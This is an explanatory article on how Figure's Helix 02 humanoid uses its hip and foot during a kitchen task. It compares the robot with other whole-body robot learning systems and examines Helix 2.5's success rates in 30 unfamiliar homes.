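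The robot can also cancel the shift by moving its centre of mass 4 cm towards the drawer, and a hip swing already moves the pelvis in that direction. Once the drawer closes and stops pushing back, the robot is leaning 4 cm too far, but its centre of mass is still well within the area between its feet.

A quick bump is also manageable. A force of 30 N for 0.2 seconds changes the speed of a 60 kg body by 0.1 m/s, a fifth of the largest sideways push in Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's training. If Figure trained S0 with similar pushes, it could correct for the bump without specific training on drawers.

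Finding the drawer may be harder than staying upright. Figure lists touch sensors only in the fingertips, so S1 cannot directly measure contact at the hip. The dishes may block part of the camera's view, and the drawer is beside the robot or slightly behind it when the hip reaches it. Each camera on Figure 03 has a 60% wider field of view than before, which helps, but S1 may still have to start the swing using an earlier view of the drawer. S0 then moves the pelvis to the target and resists the drawer's push.

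### Why is lifting the door harder?

To raise one foot, the robot first has to move its centre of mass over the other. With the feet 20 cm apart, that is a shift of about 10 cm. The sole that supports it is perhaps 10 cm wide and 25 cm long.

Raising the leg also changes the robot's balance. In the earlier example of a robot with heavy legs, it moved the body's centre of mass forward by 7.5 cm. The door adds to this effect by pressing down on the foot. A uniform 6 kg door, lying flat and hinged at one end, presses on a foot under its outer edge with about half its weight, or 30 N. Springs in a real dishwasher would support some of that load.

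If the raised foot is 50 cm in front of the standing foot and 20 cm to one side, the leg and the door together move the centre of pressure about 9.6 cm forward and 1 cm sideways. The middle of the sole is 12.5 cm from its front edge, so the robot has about 3 cm to spare unless it leans back. The dishes in its hands use up some of that margin.

| | Hip push | Foot lift |
|---|---|---|
| Feet on the floor | Two | One |
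| Sideways shift | 4 cm of an available 15 cm | 1 cm of an available 5 cm |
| Forward shift before any lean | Close to zero | 9.6 cm of an available 12.5 cm |
| Easiest way to recover | Take a step | Take the foot away from the door and put it down |

The load changes during the lift, and the edge of the door follows an arc, so the foot has to move towards the dishwasher as it rises. With a door 60 cm long, raising it by 45° lifts the edge 42 cm and moves it 18 cm towards the machine. Tangermann describes the robot as kicking the door up, which would mean that the foot pushes over a shorter distance and the door then swings by itself. A kick needs more force, and that force disappears suddenly when the foot loses contact.

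Balance errors grow quickly when a robot stands on one foot. Suppose its centre of mass is 90 cm above the floor and drifts 1 cm beyond the point where the sole can support it. Without a correction, that distance grows to almost 3 cm in half a second and about 14 cm in a second.

S1 updates its targets every 5 milliseconds, which is fast enough to respond to such a drift, but it may not have learned how. Successful demonstrations contain few near-falls, and Figure may remove the failed ones. S0, by contrast, was trained to recover from disturbances in a very large number of simulated attempts. S0 therefore contributes much more to the foot lift than to the hip push. Recordings of people kicking or standing on one leg would have helped S0 learn those poses, but not how to carry the door's weight.

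### Which tests would settle the question?

Figure could test where the movements came from by removing every hip and foot push from S1's training data and retraining S1, while leaving S0 unchanged. If the robot stopped using its hip at the drawer, the movement came from the examples in S1's data. If it still used its hip, the movement came from somewhere else, such as trial and error or video used in an earlier stage of training.

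The reverse ablation would keep S1 and retrain S0 without recordings of kicks, hip swings and standing on one leg. The new S0 might respond differently to S1's targets in general, so engineers would first have to check that it could still walk and reach normally. If the robot still moved its foot to the door but then fell, that would show that the recordings had taught S0 to balance but were not the source of the idea of using the foot. Training another version of S0 without any human recordings would show how much of the movement's human look came from S0 and how much was already in S1's targets.

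Figure ran an experiment of this kind for Helix 2.5, comparing two policies with the same architecture, task data and training settings that differed only in whether the model had first trained on Index. 박정환 reports 140 attempts at each of three tasks for both policies. A test of the hip push could be much smaller. If removing the examples reduced the use of the push from 90% of attempts to 10%, 20 attempts with each version would be enough to show the difference.

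Some tests need no retraining. Engineers could test the robot on the same drawer with its hands empty, or in a kitchen where Figure had collected no data. They could also examine the roughly 48,000 sets of targets that S1 would have produced during the original four-minute run. If the pelvis targets shifted towards the drawer, S1 produced the push. If they stayed still but the pelvis moved anyway, S0 added the movement.

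The quickest check would be to search S1's training records for every clip of a drawer closing and see whether an operator used the robot's hip. Figure's staff could do this if they labelled the Helix 02 clips with instructions, as they did for the first Helix.

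## How have other robots learned to use their feet, hips and torso?

Other robots have pushed doors with a foot, closed drawers with a leg and held heavy objects against the torso, and their developers have published more than Figure has about how the robots learned these movements. Some of the robots' controllers were trained on human motion data and others were not, so comparing them can show whether a robot needs such data to learn these movements.

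### Operators who move the robot with their own bodies

Eight months before Figure released Helix 02, a humanoid with its hands full kicked a door open, although a person was directing its movements. *TWIST* (Ze, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an operator acts out a task in front of motion capture cameras and a G1 robot copies the movement. The robot also kicked a door shut, carried a box with its feet, kicked a football and crouched to lift a box off the floor. A single network controlled the robot in all of these tasks.

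That network is a motion tracker. Its training data included about 42 hours of public recordings from AMASS and OMOMO, without movements such as climbing stairs. The team added half an hour of its own recordings, without choosing them to match the tasks. These clips substantially reduced tracking errors because they contained the noise and calibration faults of live motion capture.

A tracker that follows a live operator has no data on the person's next movements. So Ze and colleagues trained a teacher policy that received the next two seconds of each clip, then a second policy that received only the current pose. The second policy learned partly by imitating the teacher and partly by trial and error. Like Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, the team also trained with simulated forces of up to 20 N, in this case applied to both the hands and the feet. Without those forces, the robot drifted when it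 was supposed to stand still.

The robot moved about 0.9 seconds after the operator. In the earlier example of a robot on one foot, a 1 cm balance error would grow to about 10 cm in that time, so an operator could not have kept the robot upright. The tracker kept it balanced while the operator directed the kick. S1 and S0 may have divided the work in a similar way in Figure's kitchen. The team gives no success rates for the door or box tasks.

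In *TWIST2*, Ze, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced the motion capture studio with a virtual reality kit that costs about $1,000. They trained a new tracker on about 20,000 clips, plus 73 recorded with the kit. The delay fell below 0.1 seconds, and one operator could record 46 demonstrations of carrying objects in under 20 minutes.

The team then trained a second network to replace the operator. It receives the robot's camera image and its own recent commands, and produces about two seconds of whole-body commands, including a target for every joint. The tracker used in teleoperation carries them out. The network and tracker resemble S1 and S0, although the network sends 30 commands a second rather than S1's 200.

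In one test, the robot had to kick a T-shaped box along the floor to a target. After training on 50 demonstrations, it succeeded in six of seven trials. The test was small, and a robot that succeeds half the time would do at least as well in about one of every 16 such tests.

In the demonstrations, the robot always kicked with its left foot and then stepped forward with its right to keep its balance. The trained robot did the same. It could not walk around the box to kick from a better angle. Its tracker had learned from recordings to walk in any direction, but the demonstrations had not shown the robot when to do so.

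### Demonstrations without a robot

The closest match to closing a drawer with the hip came in September 2026, when Chen, Jiang and colleagues trained a G1 to lift its right foot and push a drawer shut with its toe (*EgoHumanoid-V2*). For training examples, the team recorded 200 human demonstrations with a neck-mounted camera and body trackers instead of teleoperating the robot through the task.

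The team ran each recorded movement through SONIC, NVIDIA's general tracker, in simulation to find out how a G1 would perform it. They then trained a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into robot actions, to produce the matching commands for SONIC. On the real robot, the model generated commands from the camera image, and SONIC moved the joints.

Copying the person's pose was not accurate enough. In simulation, the soles of the robot's feet were on average 7.2 cm from their intended positions. The team corrected this in two stages:

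1. **Adjust the reference.** Inverse kinematics changed the robot's planned pose to bring its feet closer to the person's foot positions.
2. **Correct what the tracker does.** Software replayed the movement in simulation, measured the remaining error and adjusted the commands to SONIC, repeating this over several rounds.

The average error fell to 5.8 cm. The team also tried correcting the leg joints while SONIC was running, but the simulated robot fell in all 15 attempts at the drawer task. Those corrections overrode some of SONIC's joint commands without adjusting the others, which can upset the robot's balance.

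The real robot scored 61.7% over 20 trials. Each trial had three stages, from placing the foot to closing the drawer fully, and the robot earned a third of a point for each stage it completed. It therefore completed 37 of 60 stages, and could have closed the drawer fully in anywhere from 0 to 12 trials.

Chen and colleagues compared human demonstrations with teleoperation on two other tasks, closing a laptop and pulling a curtain. A human demonstration took 33 seconds of labour on average, and a teleoperated one took 141 seconds. About two hours of labour per task therefore produced either 200 human demonstrations or 50 teleoperated ones. Policies trained on the human demonstrations scored 53%, while those trained on the teleoperated ones scored 60%.

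NVIDIA left movements that relied on furniture out of the training data for SONIC, a general tracker. SONIC could still push a drawer with a toe when another network sent it suitable commands.

### How Atlas learned to step, squat and lift

Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute used teleoperation with a different kind of controller. In a video from August 2025, the Atlas robot stepped, set its feet wide apart and squatted as it sorted robot parts. According to Toyota (2025), it kept working when someone moved a box, partly closed it and put parts on the floor.

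The first version of Atlas's teleoperation system tracked the operator's head, hands and chest. Atlas could crouch and reach, but the operator could not reposition its feet. Boston Dynamics then added a tracker to each of the operator's feet, which let Atlas reach into a low bin with its feet apart and knees bent, without hitting the sides.

Atlas uses a network of 450 million parameters, trained on operators' demonstrations with real and simulated robots. The network's outputs include positions for the hands, torso and each foot. A model predictive controller then calculates how the robot can reach those positions without falling. Human movement therefore entered the system through the operators' demonstrations rather than the controller.

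Early versions of the network could not handle a fallen part or a closed lid. The team added demonstrations of recovering from these problems and retrained the network without changing the algorithm. Figure says it added bedroom skills to Helix 02 in much the same way. Boston Dynamics gives no success rate for the parts-sorting task.

In May 2026 the company released another video, in which Atlas squatted, picked up a small fridge and carried it to a table. Asia Business Daily's *Boston Dynamics Unveils Humanoid Robot Video* describes how the robot then turned only its upper body by 180 degrees, farther than any person can turn at the waist, to put the fridge down.

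Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, who work on Atlas, say they trained this movement from a simple animation. They rewarded the policy for staying close to the animation and for keeping the fridge correctly positioned in the robot's grippers. During millions of hours of simulated practice, they varied the fridge's weight, the floor's friction and the motors' strength, and pushed and pulled both the robot and the fridge.

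The policy adapted to the fridge using the robot's sense of its own body, without relying on cameras. It had trained with loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kg), but the real robot moved a fridge weighing more than 100 pounds (45 kg). TechRadar reports that the fridge in the video weighed 50 pounds. The engineers say Atlas learned the move "very consistently" but do not publish a success rate.

This is motion tracking, like S0's training, but the reference is an animation instead of human recordings. An animation suits a single planned movement, but recordings are more practical for a controller that has to follow many different movements, because someone would otherwise have to animate each one.

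### Leaning, bracing and bending

The robotics company 1X claims that its home humanoid, NEO, can lean and brace itself against things. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) gives the example of putting a hand on a wall while pulling open a heavy door. Redwood is a 160-million-parameter model that runs about five times a second. It produces commands for the arms, hands, walking and pelvis together, so the robot can lean as it reaches.

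1X trained Redwood on recordings of teleoperated and autonomous attempts by its robots NEO and EVE. Redwood learned its actions from the successful attempts. The failed ones still helped train it to predict the positions of hands and objects in the camera image.

A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, keeps NEO balanced as it follows whole-body movements. An operator cannot specify such movements with a joystick, so 1X trained a planner that turns simple commands, such as a walking direction, into movements resembling those in motion capture data. The controller can also make NEO sit, kneel, get up from the floor and climb stairs.

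In this design, the human-like movements come from the planner and controller, while Redwood's training examples determine what NEO does with them. 1X has not published success rates for leaning or bracing. According to The Robot Report, an operator controlled NEO during the company's long-running demonstration at NVIDIA's 2025 conference. NEO's "cognitive core" is now a different model, the 1X World Model, so the robot may no longer use the Redwood design.

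A robot can also learn to use its torso without copying a person's torso. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BEHAVIOR ROBOT SUITE*, taught household tasks to a two-armed robot on wheels. An operator moved a pair of small model arms to control the robot's arms, and used a thumbstick to bend the robot at the hips and turn its waist.

The trained policies succeeded 58% of the time on average across five tasks, and 93% at best. In one task, the robot opened a dishwasher, collected bowls from another table, loaded them and closed the door. Small torso errors matter because a 10-degree error at the robot's knee joint can move its hands by 14 cm. The policy therefore chooses the movement of the wheels first, then the torso, then the arms. Because the robot has a wheeled base, it doesn't have to balance on two legs.

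### Using a foot without human examples

Four-legged robots have learned to handle objects with their feet without any recordings of people. Arm, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Pedipulate*, trained a robot called ANYmal to move its right front foot to a target point. The main reward depended only on d, the distance in metres between the foot and the target:

reward = 15 × exp(−d / 0.8)

Penalties discouraged high joint torques, jerky movements, collisions and falls. The reward did not specify a pose for the body or the other legs. At first the targets were within easy reach. As the policy improved, the team placed them further away, and the robot learned to move on three legs while holding the fourth in the air. Training took 5.5 hours on one graphics card.

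On the real robot, an operator moved the target with a joystick or set it on a screen. ANYmal pushed down a door handle and walked through the door while holding it open with its foot. It also opened a fridge, carried a 2 kg backpack and pressed a small button 1.25 m above the floor. Its foot was 5.7 cm from the target on average, close to SONIC's foot error on a real G1, although the two teams measured the error differently.

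Arm and colleagues do not report success rates for these tasks. Their policy also had no information about obstacles around the robot, a limitation that *Perceptive Pedipulation with Local Obstacle Avoidance* (2024) addresses.

*Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes ReLIC, a system that let a robot use a leg and an arm together. ReLIC controlled Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm on its back. Spot lifted the lid of a storage box with one leg while its arm held a blanket, much as Figure's robot used its foot while its hands were full. It also closed drawers with a leg and pressed the pedals of bins.

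ReLIC gives each limb one of two jobs:

command = m × (command to reach a target) + (1 − m) × (command to walk or stand)

Each limb has a value m, which is 1 when the limb is handling an object and 0 when it is supporting the robot. Inverse kinematics produces the commands for limbs handling objects, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning produces the commands for limbs supporting the robot. A leg can switch between these roles while the robot is walking.

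The training used rules about footstep timing instead of recorded movement. Under these rules, the policy earned more reward for trotting on four legs and for stepping in a regular three-part rhythm on three legs. When the team removed this part of the reward, the robot bounced repeatedly and fell while being tested on following targets. The robot needed some guidance about how to move, but it didn't have to come from a person's movements.

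ReLIC succeeded 78.9% of the time across 12 real tasks. Its targets came from an operator, from a person who clicked on contact points in a 3D image, or from the language model GPT-4o. In the drawer task, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to use the leg for the lower drawer and the arm for the upper one, leaving it to choose where to touch them.

Spot stood on three legs for more than ten minutes without having to adjust its balance. A humanoid that raises one foot has only the other sole to stand on, so Spot's results transfer only partly to Figure's robot. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists two-legged balance and foot placement among the extra difficulties of getting a humanoid through a door. It also describes DoorMan, a humanoid door-opening policy that was trained in simulation and uses ordinary camera images. DoorMan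 is evidence that humanoids can learn to open doors in simulation, but not that they can learn to do it with a raised foot.

### What do these cases suggest about Helix 02?

| System and robot | Source of the low-level controller | Source of the task behaviour | Body parts used | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST, G1 | About 42 hours of human motion | Live operator | Feet, torso and arms | Not published |
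| TWIST2, G1 | About 20,000 motion clips | 50 teleoperated demonstrations | Foot | 6 of 7 trials |
| EgoHumanoid-V2, G1 | SONIC, trained on human motion | 200 human demonstrations | Foot | 61.7%, with partial credit |
| Atlas sorting parts | Model predictive control | Teleoperated demonstrations | Hands, torso and feet | Not published |
| Atlas lifting a fridge | Reinforcement learning from an animation | The same animation | Arms, torso and legs | Not published |
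| Redwood, NEO | Reinforcement learning with targets resembling human motion | Teleoperated and autonomous episodes | Hands, pelvis and legs | Not published |
| BEHAVIOR Robot Suite, wheeled robot | Conventional joint and wheel control | Teleoperated demonstrations | Arms and torso | 58% on average |
| Pedipulate, ANYmal | Reward for reaching foot targets | Live operator | Foot | Not published |
| ReLIC, Spot | Walking rewards and inverse kinematics | Operator, clicked points or language model | Feet and arm | 78.9% on average |

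Robots do not need human motion data to learn to use their torsos or feet on objects. Atlas learned from an animation to lift the fridge, and ANYmal and Spot learned to use their feet from rewards. The evidence is weaker for a two-legged robot lifting a dishwasher door, because every humanoid in the table that pushed or kicked an object with a raised foot used a tracker trained on human motion. Those teams may have chosen trackers for convenience, since an operator can control one just by moving, and none of them tested an alternative on the same task.

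A robot can also learn whole-body movement from less human motion data than Figure used. TWIST's tracker trained on about 4% as many hours of data as S0 and could still kick a door with its hands full. Figure's larger collection may have made S0 more reliable or given it a wider range of movements, but TWIST does not report success rates, so the two can't be compared.

In all of these systems, the use of a particular body part came from a person or from task training. No team traced it to the general recordings used to train a balance controller. SONIC had learned from hundreds of hours of movement, but the G1 still needed demonstrations to learn when and where to push the drawer. This supports the view that someone demonstrated Helix 02's foot and hip movements, but only indirectly, because no team tested whether a robot would start using its foot without being shown or told to.

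The demonstrations could have been collected without teleoperation. EgoHumanoid-V2 shows that people wearing sensors can teach a robot to close a drawer with its foot. However, its robot often failed to complete the task, and the system appeared eight months after Helix 02.

None of these robots closed a drawer with its hip. The closest example is Atlas, which held a fridge against its body after practising with a simulated one. Figure has not said whether S0 practised with objects. But closing a drawer takes much less force than holding a fridge, and the G1's toe push suggests that a tracker can handle light contact with furniture even if its recordings included no such contact.

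## How well do Helix 02 and its successor work when tested?

Figure has not published a success rate for Helix 02 in the kitchen. In September 2026, it ran its own test of the next version, Helix 2.5, in homes where it had collected no training data. Helix 2.5 completed 56% of the chores it attempted. The chores were tidying toys, folding towels and making beds, so the results are weak evidence of how reliably a robot can lift a door with its foot or close a drawer with its hip.

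### What can one video show?

The kitchen video shows that the robot completed the task at least once. Without knowing the number of attempts, nobody outside Figure can tell whether the robot succeeds almost every time or succeeded only once in dozens of tries.

The length of the task makes this uncertainty large. Suppose each of the 61 actions has the same chance of success, p, and a single failure ruins the run:

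chance of completing the task = p^61

If each action succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would complete 54% of its runs. At 95%, it would complete 4.4%, or about one in 23. Twenty-three four-minute attempts take about an hour and a half, plus the time to put the dishes back, so Figure could have filmed a complete run within a day even with the less reliable robot. This calculation is rough because a robot can often repeat a failed grasp without failing the run.

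The Decoder mentions two further limits. Figure showed only one kitchen, so it is unclear how the robot would cope with a different layout. The dishes were also plastic, so the robot could grip them too hard or drop them without breaking them.

Tony Zhao, who co-founded and runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, publicly asked why Figure had shown only plastic dishes. Brett Adcock responded with a video of a robot handling glassware, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). The video shows that the robot can handle glass, but not how often it would break it.

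### Was a person controlling the robot?

Figure says the robot worked autonomously. The Decoder called the video a notable improvement "if the actions really happened without human intervention as claimed".

Video is poor evidence that a robot is acting autonomously. In the TWIST experiments, a G1 robot kicked a door open with its hands full while copying a person's movements, and a viewer who saw only the robot might have thought it was autonomous. To check, outside observers would need the robot's control logs or permission to cut its network connection while it worked.

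In May 2026 Figure showed its robots sorting parcels in a live broadcast. 雷科技's *Figure机器人自跳熔炉！复刻《终结者》名场面，施瓦辛格亲自站台* (2026) says the company planned to stream for 8 hours but streamed for 48, after Adcock promised to continue until something broke. A robot then competed with a human intern at sorting for 10 hours. A live broadcast prevents a company from choosing its best take, but it is weaker evidence against remote control, since operators can work in shifts.

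There are also doubts about how much work Figure's robots have done. Figure reports 1,250 hours on the line at BMW's plant and more than 30,000 cars, but 雷科技 mentions press reports that a single robot had practised there outside production hours.

The Helix 2.5 results offer some indirect support for Figure's claim of autonomy. The robot failed to put away all the toys in 60% of trials, which looks more like the work of an imperfect policy than of a practised human operator. But those trials used a later model, so they cannot confirm that the robot acted autonomously in the kitchen.

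### Later tasks with Helix 02

A little over a month after the kitchen video, Figure published *Helix Tidies the Living Room*, in which a robot running Helix 02 sprays and wipes a table, scoops blocks into a bin, tosses a pillow onto the sofa and finds the right button on a remote control to turn off the television.

Figure's *Helix 02 Makes the Bed* describes two robots tidying a bedroom in under two minutes. They open doors, hang up clothes, take out rubbish and spread a duvet together. Both run the same policy, but they exchange no messages and no central program coordinates them. Each robot has to judge from its cameras what the other is about to do. This is difficult with a duvet because whenever one robot pulls, the fabric the other is holding changes shape.

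In all three rooms, the robot used more than its hands:

| Situation | Kitchen | Living room | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hands are busy | Closes a drawer with its hip and lifts a door with its foot | Holds a towel or a container under one arm | Opens a bin by pressing the pedal with its foot |
| The whole body has to move with the hands | Carries dishes across the room | Side-steps between a coffee table and a sofa | Pushes a chair under a desk and steps clear of an opening door |

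Of these, moving the chair is the most like the hip push. The robot grips the chair with both hands, but Figure says much of the force comes from its foot placement and posture. As with the drawer, the robot has to push without tipping itself backwards.

Figure credits these later skills to new data, not new algorithms. If S0 also stayed the same, one balance controller supported the foot lift, the bin pedal and the chair without new recordings of human movement. Figure has not said whether it retrained S0 between the videos, and it gives no success rates for either room.

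In the longest demonstration, Helix 02 ran a logistics task autonomously for 200 hours, according to 华尔街见闻. This run may have included the 48-hour broadcast. At an assumed rate of one parcel every four seconds, a robot would handle 180,000 parcels, so counting its mistakes would give a very precise error rate for that one job. The run is good evidence of endurance, but parcel sorting repeats a few movements in one place and involves much less variety than housework.

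### From motion data to video of people at work

Helix 02 learned these tasks from data Figure collected where the robots would work. Collecting such data in every customer's home would be slow and expensive, so Figure began collecting video of people instead.

Figure announced Project Go-Big in 2025 with Brookfield, an investment company that owns more than 100,000 homes. Helix learned to navigate from the project's first-person video, without any robot demonstrations. When someone said "Go water the plants", for example, the robot could find its way through a cluttered home, but it had not learned to water them.

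Index, which followed in 2026, is much larger. People download an app, record themselves doing chores or paid work, and receive money for the videos. They can also visit someone else's home to help with the housework and record it there. When Figure launched Index publicly in August, it had:

- 264,000 downloads in 108 countries and more than 44,000 weekly users
- over 16 million videos
- 30 minutes of new video arriving every second
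- $15 million in payments to contributors, or about 94 cents per video on average

By October, more than 90,000 people were contributing each week and 35 minutes of data were coming in every second, according to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*.

Every 1,000 hours of Index covers 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places, an average of 2.7 hours per task and 8.6 hours per place. To keep the variety high, software discards new video that is too similar to video already accepted, and Figure sets quotas for different tasks. Automatic filters remove poor recordings, people check samples for fraud, and the system adds written descriptions of what happens in each video.

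Index takes in 35 minutes of video every second, so it gathers 1,000 hours, the size of S0's original collection, in less than half an hour. But a robot can learn mainly what to do from Index, while it can learn how a body can move from motion data. For example, a video of someone making a bed shows which corner the person took hold of and how the duvet moved, which joint positions alone do not.

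The boundary is not absolute, because software can estimate a person's pose from video. In its launch post for Index, Figure does not explain how it turns the videos into actions a robot could imitate.

### The test in 30 homes

Adcock (2026) announced Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026. Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and brought in Figure 03 robots to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a summary of Figure's write-up, gives the fullest account of the method.

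Figure calls the test "zero-shot", which means that a model performs a task without training examples of that specific case. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained a separate policy for each of the three chores on examples recorded elsewhere. All three policies started from the same pretrained model.

To keep the homes and objects unfamiliar, Figure collected no data in the homes and set the test toys, towels and bedding aside in advance. An AI model searched the task data for those objects, and people reviewed the results. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were the ones already in the homes. Each policy stayed the same in all 30 homes, and Figure did not use the trials to choose which version of a policy to test.

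Before each trial, people scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, put the towels down crumpled, or messed up the bed. The robot then had to meet these conditions:

| Chore | Requirement for success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel |
| Making the bed | Both pillows and both upper corners of the duvet in the top third of the bed, with the duvet spread flat | 1 minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet |

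The robot received no partial credit. If it folded four towels and left one outside the basket, it failed the trial. It also failed if a person had to step in for safety.

The time limits were generous compared with a person's speed. The robot had up to 12 minutes for four towels, and 智东西 timed it at more than five minutes in one of Figure's clips. Adcock posted four hours of footage from the homes. If five minutes was typical, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last more than seven hours, so the footage cannot show every trial at normal speed.

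Figure ran 140 trials of each chore with Helix 2.5 and another 140 with a policy that had not trained on Index:

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All chores | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Many reports of the test give 9% rather than 8% for the policy without Index. As 박정환 points out, Figure wrote 9% in its text, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%. The difference does not affect the conclusion.

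Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 48-point gap either. If the 420 trials were independent, random variation would usually move the 56% up or down by less than five percentage points. Trials in the same home are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger, but still far smaller than the gap.

Adcock and Corey Lynch, Figure's head of AI, stressed that the robot had succeeded in every home, 爱范儿 reports. This means the robot completed at least one trial in each home, which is likely with this many trials. If Figure divided the trials evenly, each home had 14, and a robot with a 56% success rate would fail all 14 only about once in 100,000 times. The robot may still have failed at some chores in some homes. At 40% success and fewer than five toy trials per home, about three of the 30 homes would probably have had no successful toy trial.

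### Why did the robot do worst with toys?

Tidying toys had the lowest success rate, but it also required the most successes in a row. If the robot has the same independent chance of success with each of the 14 toys, a 40% success rate on the whole task implies about 94% per toy (0.40^(1/14)).

| Chore | Items | Implied success per item without Index | Implied success per item with Index |
|---|---|---|---|
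| Tidying toys | 14 | 81% | 94% |
| Folding towels | 4 | 54% | 89% |
| Making the bed | 4 | 58% | 91% |

By this estimate, the robot was better at putting away one toy than at folding one towel. The figures are approximate because its failures were probably not independent. A badly lit room or a cramped layout would affect several toys at once.

The estimate also shows how strict scoring enlarges a difference. With Index, complete successes at tidying toys rose eightfold, from 7 to 56, while the implied failure rate per toy fell by a factor of about three, from 19% to 6%. Both measures are fair, but a household happy to pick up the last toy itself would care more about the failure rate per toy.

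### What did the Index experiment measure?

The two policies in this ablation differed only in their weights at the start of training on chores. One began with random weights and the other with weights pretrained on Index. The evaluation was blind, which normally means that the people scoring the trials do not know which policy is controlling the robot. The extra 48 points are therefore good evidence that Index helped.

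These results do not show that Index is better than other kinds of pretraining. Unlike Helix 02, the comparison policy did not start from a vision-language model, so it had to learn to recognise a towel from the task data alone. A policy that did start from one might have scored well above 8%. Figure would need to test such a policy to find out how much Index adds to its previous method.

Figure also reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of Index, to show that it had not built the collection around the test. But Index receives 35 minutes of video a second, or 50,400 hours a day before filtering, and 1.90% of a day's video is about 960 hours. The model could therefore have learned from a very large number of people making beds. The result would be no less useful, but it is unclear how much the robot gained from videos of unrelated activities.

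The experiment did not vary the human motion data used to train S0. Figure had trained the original S0 separately, and the ablation held the architecture constant. If Helix 2.5 still has a layer like S0, both policies presumably used the same one, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Both policies could still have needed it, because a robot that fell whenever it bent down for a toy would have scored close to zero with or without Index.

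The reported results do not separate falls from dropped objects, poor folds and missed time limits. The 183 failed trials may include many falls or none, so they cannot be used to judge balance.

The robot used its whole body to correct mistakes. When it missed an object or lost its grip on the duvet, it stepped back, changed its stance or walked around to the other side of the bed. 华尔街见闻 reports that Figure regards this ability to recover as an important effect of pretraining on Index. That fits how Helix 02 divides work between its layers, although the experiment did not test this division directly.

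### How does Helix 2.5 compare with Helix 02?

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained on site for the same task. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched that policy's success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes with half as much task data.

This comparison is one of the few indications of how reliable Helix 02 was. If the two models had similar success rates and Figure scored them the same way, Helix 02 completed its household chore, at a site it had trained on, between 40% and 67% of the time, depending on which chore it was. The kitchen task was different and longer, so Helix 02's success rate there could have been higher or lower, but the comparison gives no reason to assume that it was close to perfect at sites it had trained on.

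Figure says the result halves the cost of teaching a behaviour and makes the behaviour work in 30 times as many places. That cost covers only the examples for each chore and excludes Index, for which payments to contributors alone had reached $15 million by August. Those payments do not rise with each new customer, so Index becomes good value if Figure can reuse it for many chores and thousands of homes.

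The comparison is also less controlled than the ablation, because the two models differed in their pretraining as well as in the amount and source of their task data. It shows that the new approach as a whole needed less data for each chore, but not which change was responsible.

### Will more video keep improving the robot?

To test whether a larger Index would help, Figure trained one model on a base amount of its data and three others on two, four and eight times as much. Each larger set contained the smaller ones. All four models were the same size and had the same later training on chores.

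Figure then measured each model's prediction loss, a measure of how far its predicted next action was from the recorded one in examples it had not trained on. The loss fell with every doubling of the data. Figure used only the three smaller models to predict the largest model's loss before training it. The prediction was off by 0.54% of the total fall in loss between the smallest and largest models.

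A prediction like this is possible when the loss follows a regular curve, known as a scaling law. Language models often follow a curve of this form:

loss = E + A × D^(−α)

D is the amount of data, and E, A and α are constants. On this curve, each doubling of D lowers the loss by a fixed fraction of the previous drop. For example, if the first doubling lowered the loss by 10 units and the second by 8, the third should lower it by 6.4. The total drop would be 24.4 units, and an error of 0.54% would be about 0.13 units, which would make the prediction of the last drop very accurate. Figure may have used a different formula.

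极客公园 notes that the robotics company Generalist had already reported scaling laws for robot training in 2025. Figure claims only that its scaling law is the first measured for the transfer of human data to a humanoid.

The result seems to contrast with the motion tracking experiments, in which more hours of similar movement made little difference. But a tracker is given the movement to carry out. Figure's model has to choose the next action from what the robot senses, so it can benefit more from training data that covers many different homes and objects.

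A lower prediction loss does not guarantee more finished chores. A robot could get slightly better at predicting most movements and still lose its grip on the same kind of towel. The reported results give success rates only with and without Index, not for each of the four amounts of data, so the curve does not show how much more video Figure would need to raise the success rate from 56% to, say, 90%.

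Figure also tested only three doublings of the data. It hopes to expand its data collection 100-fold, which would be more than six further doublings. The trend could weaken as the data grows, particularly if the model stays the same size and runs out of capacity to learn from the extra video.

Figure is investing as if the trend will continue. Fox reports that the company has initially committed $3.5 billion to computing infrastructure, which could grow to more than $6 billion. Its partner Nscale is due to supply up to 100,000 NVIDIA graphics cards, starting in the second half of 2027.

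### Is 56% good enough?

Completing long chores in 30 unfamiliar homes is a strong research result for a walking humanoid. But making the bed correctly 67% of the time would be a low success rate for a finished product, since the robot would leave the bed unfinished about ten mornings a month.

Zhao made the second point soon after the announcement, writing that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. Homes contain fragile objects, children and pets, so a failure can be worse than an unfinished chore. His own company reports that its ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments successfully (99.1%).

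极客公园 warns against comparing the two results directly, because a trial meant folding one garment for Sunday and four towels for Figure. At Sunday's rate of 99.1% per garment, a robot would fold four in a row 96% of the time, still above Helix 2.5's 62%. But Figure's robot also had to walk, balance and put the towels in a basket in a home it had never entered, so the adjusted rates still do not show which model is better.

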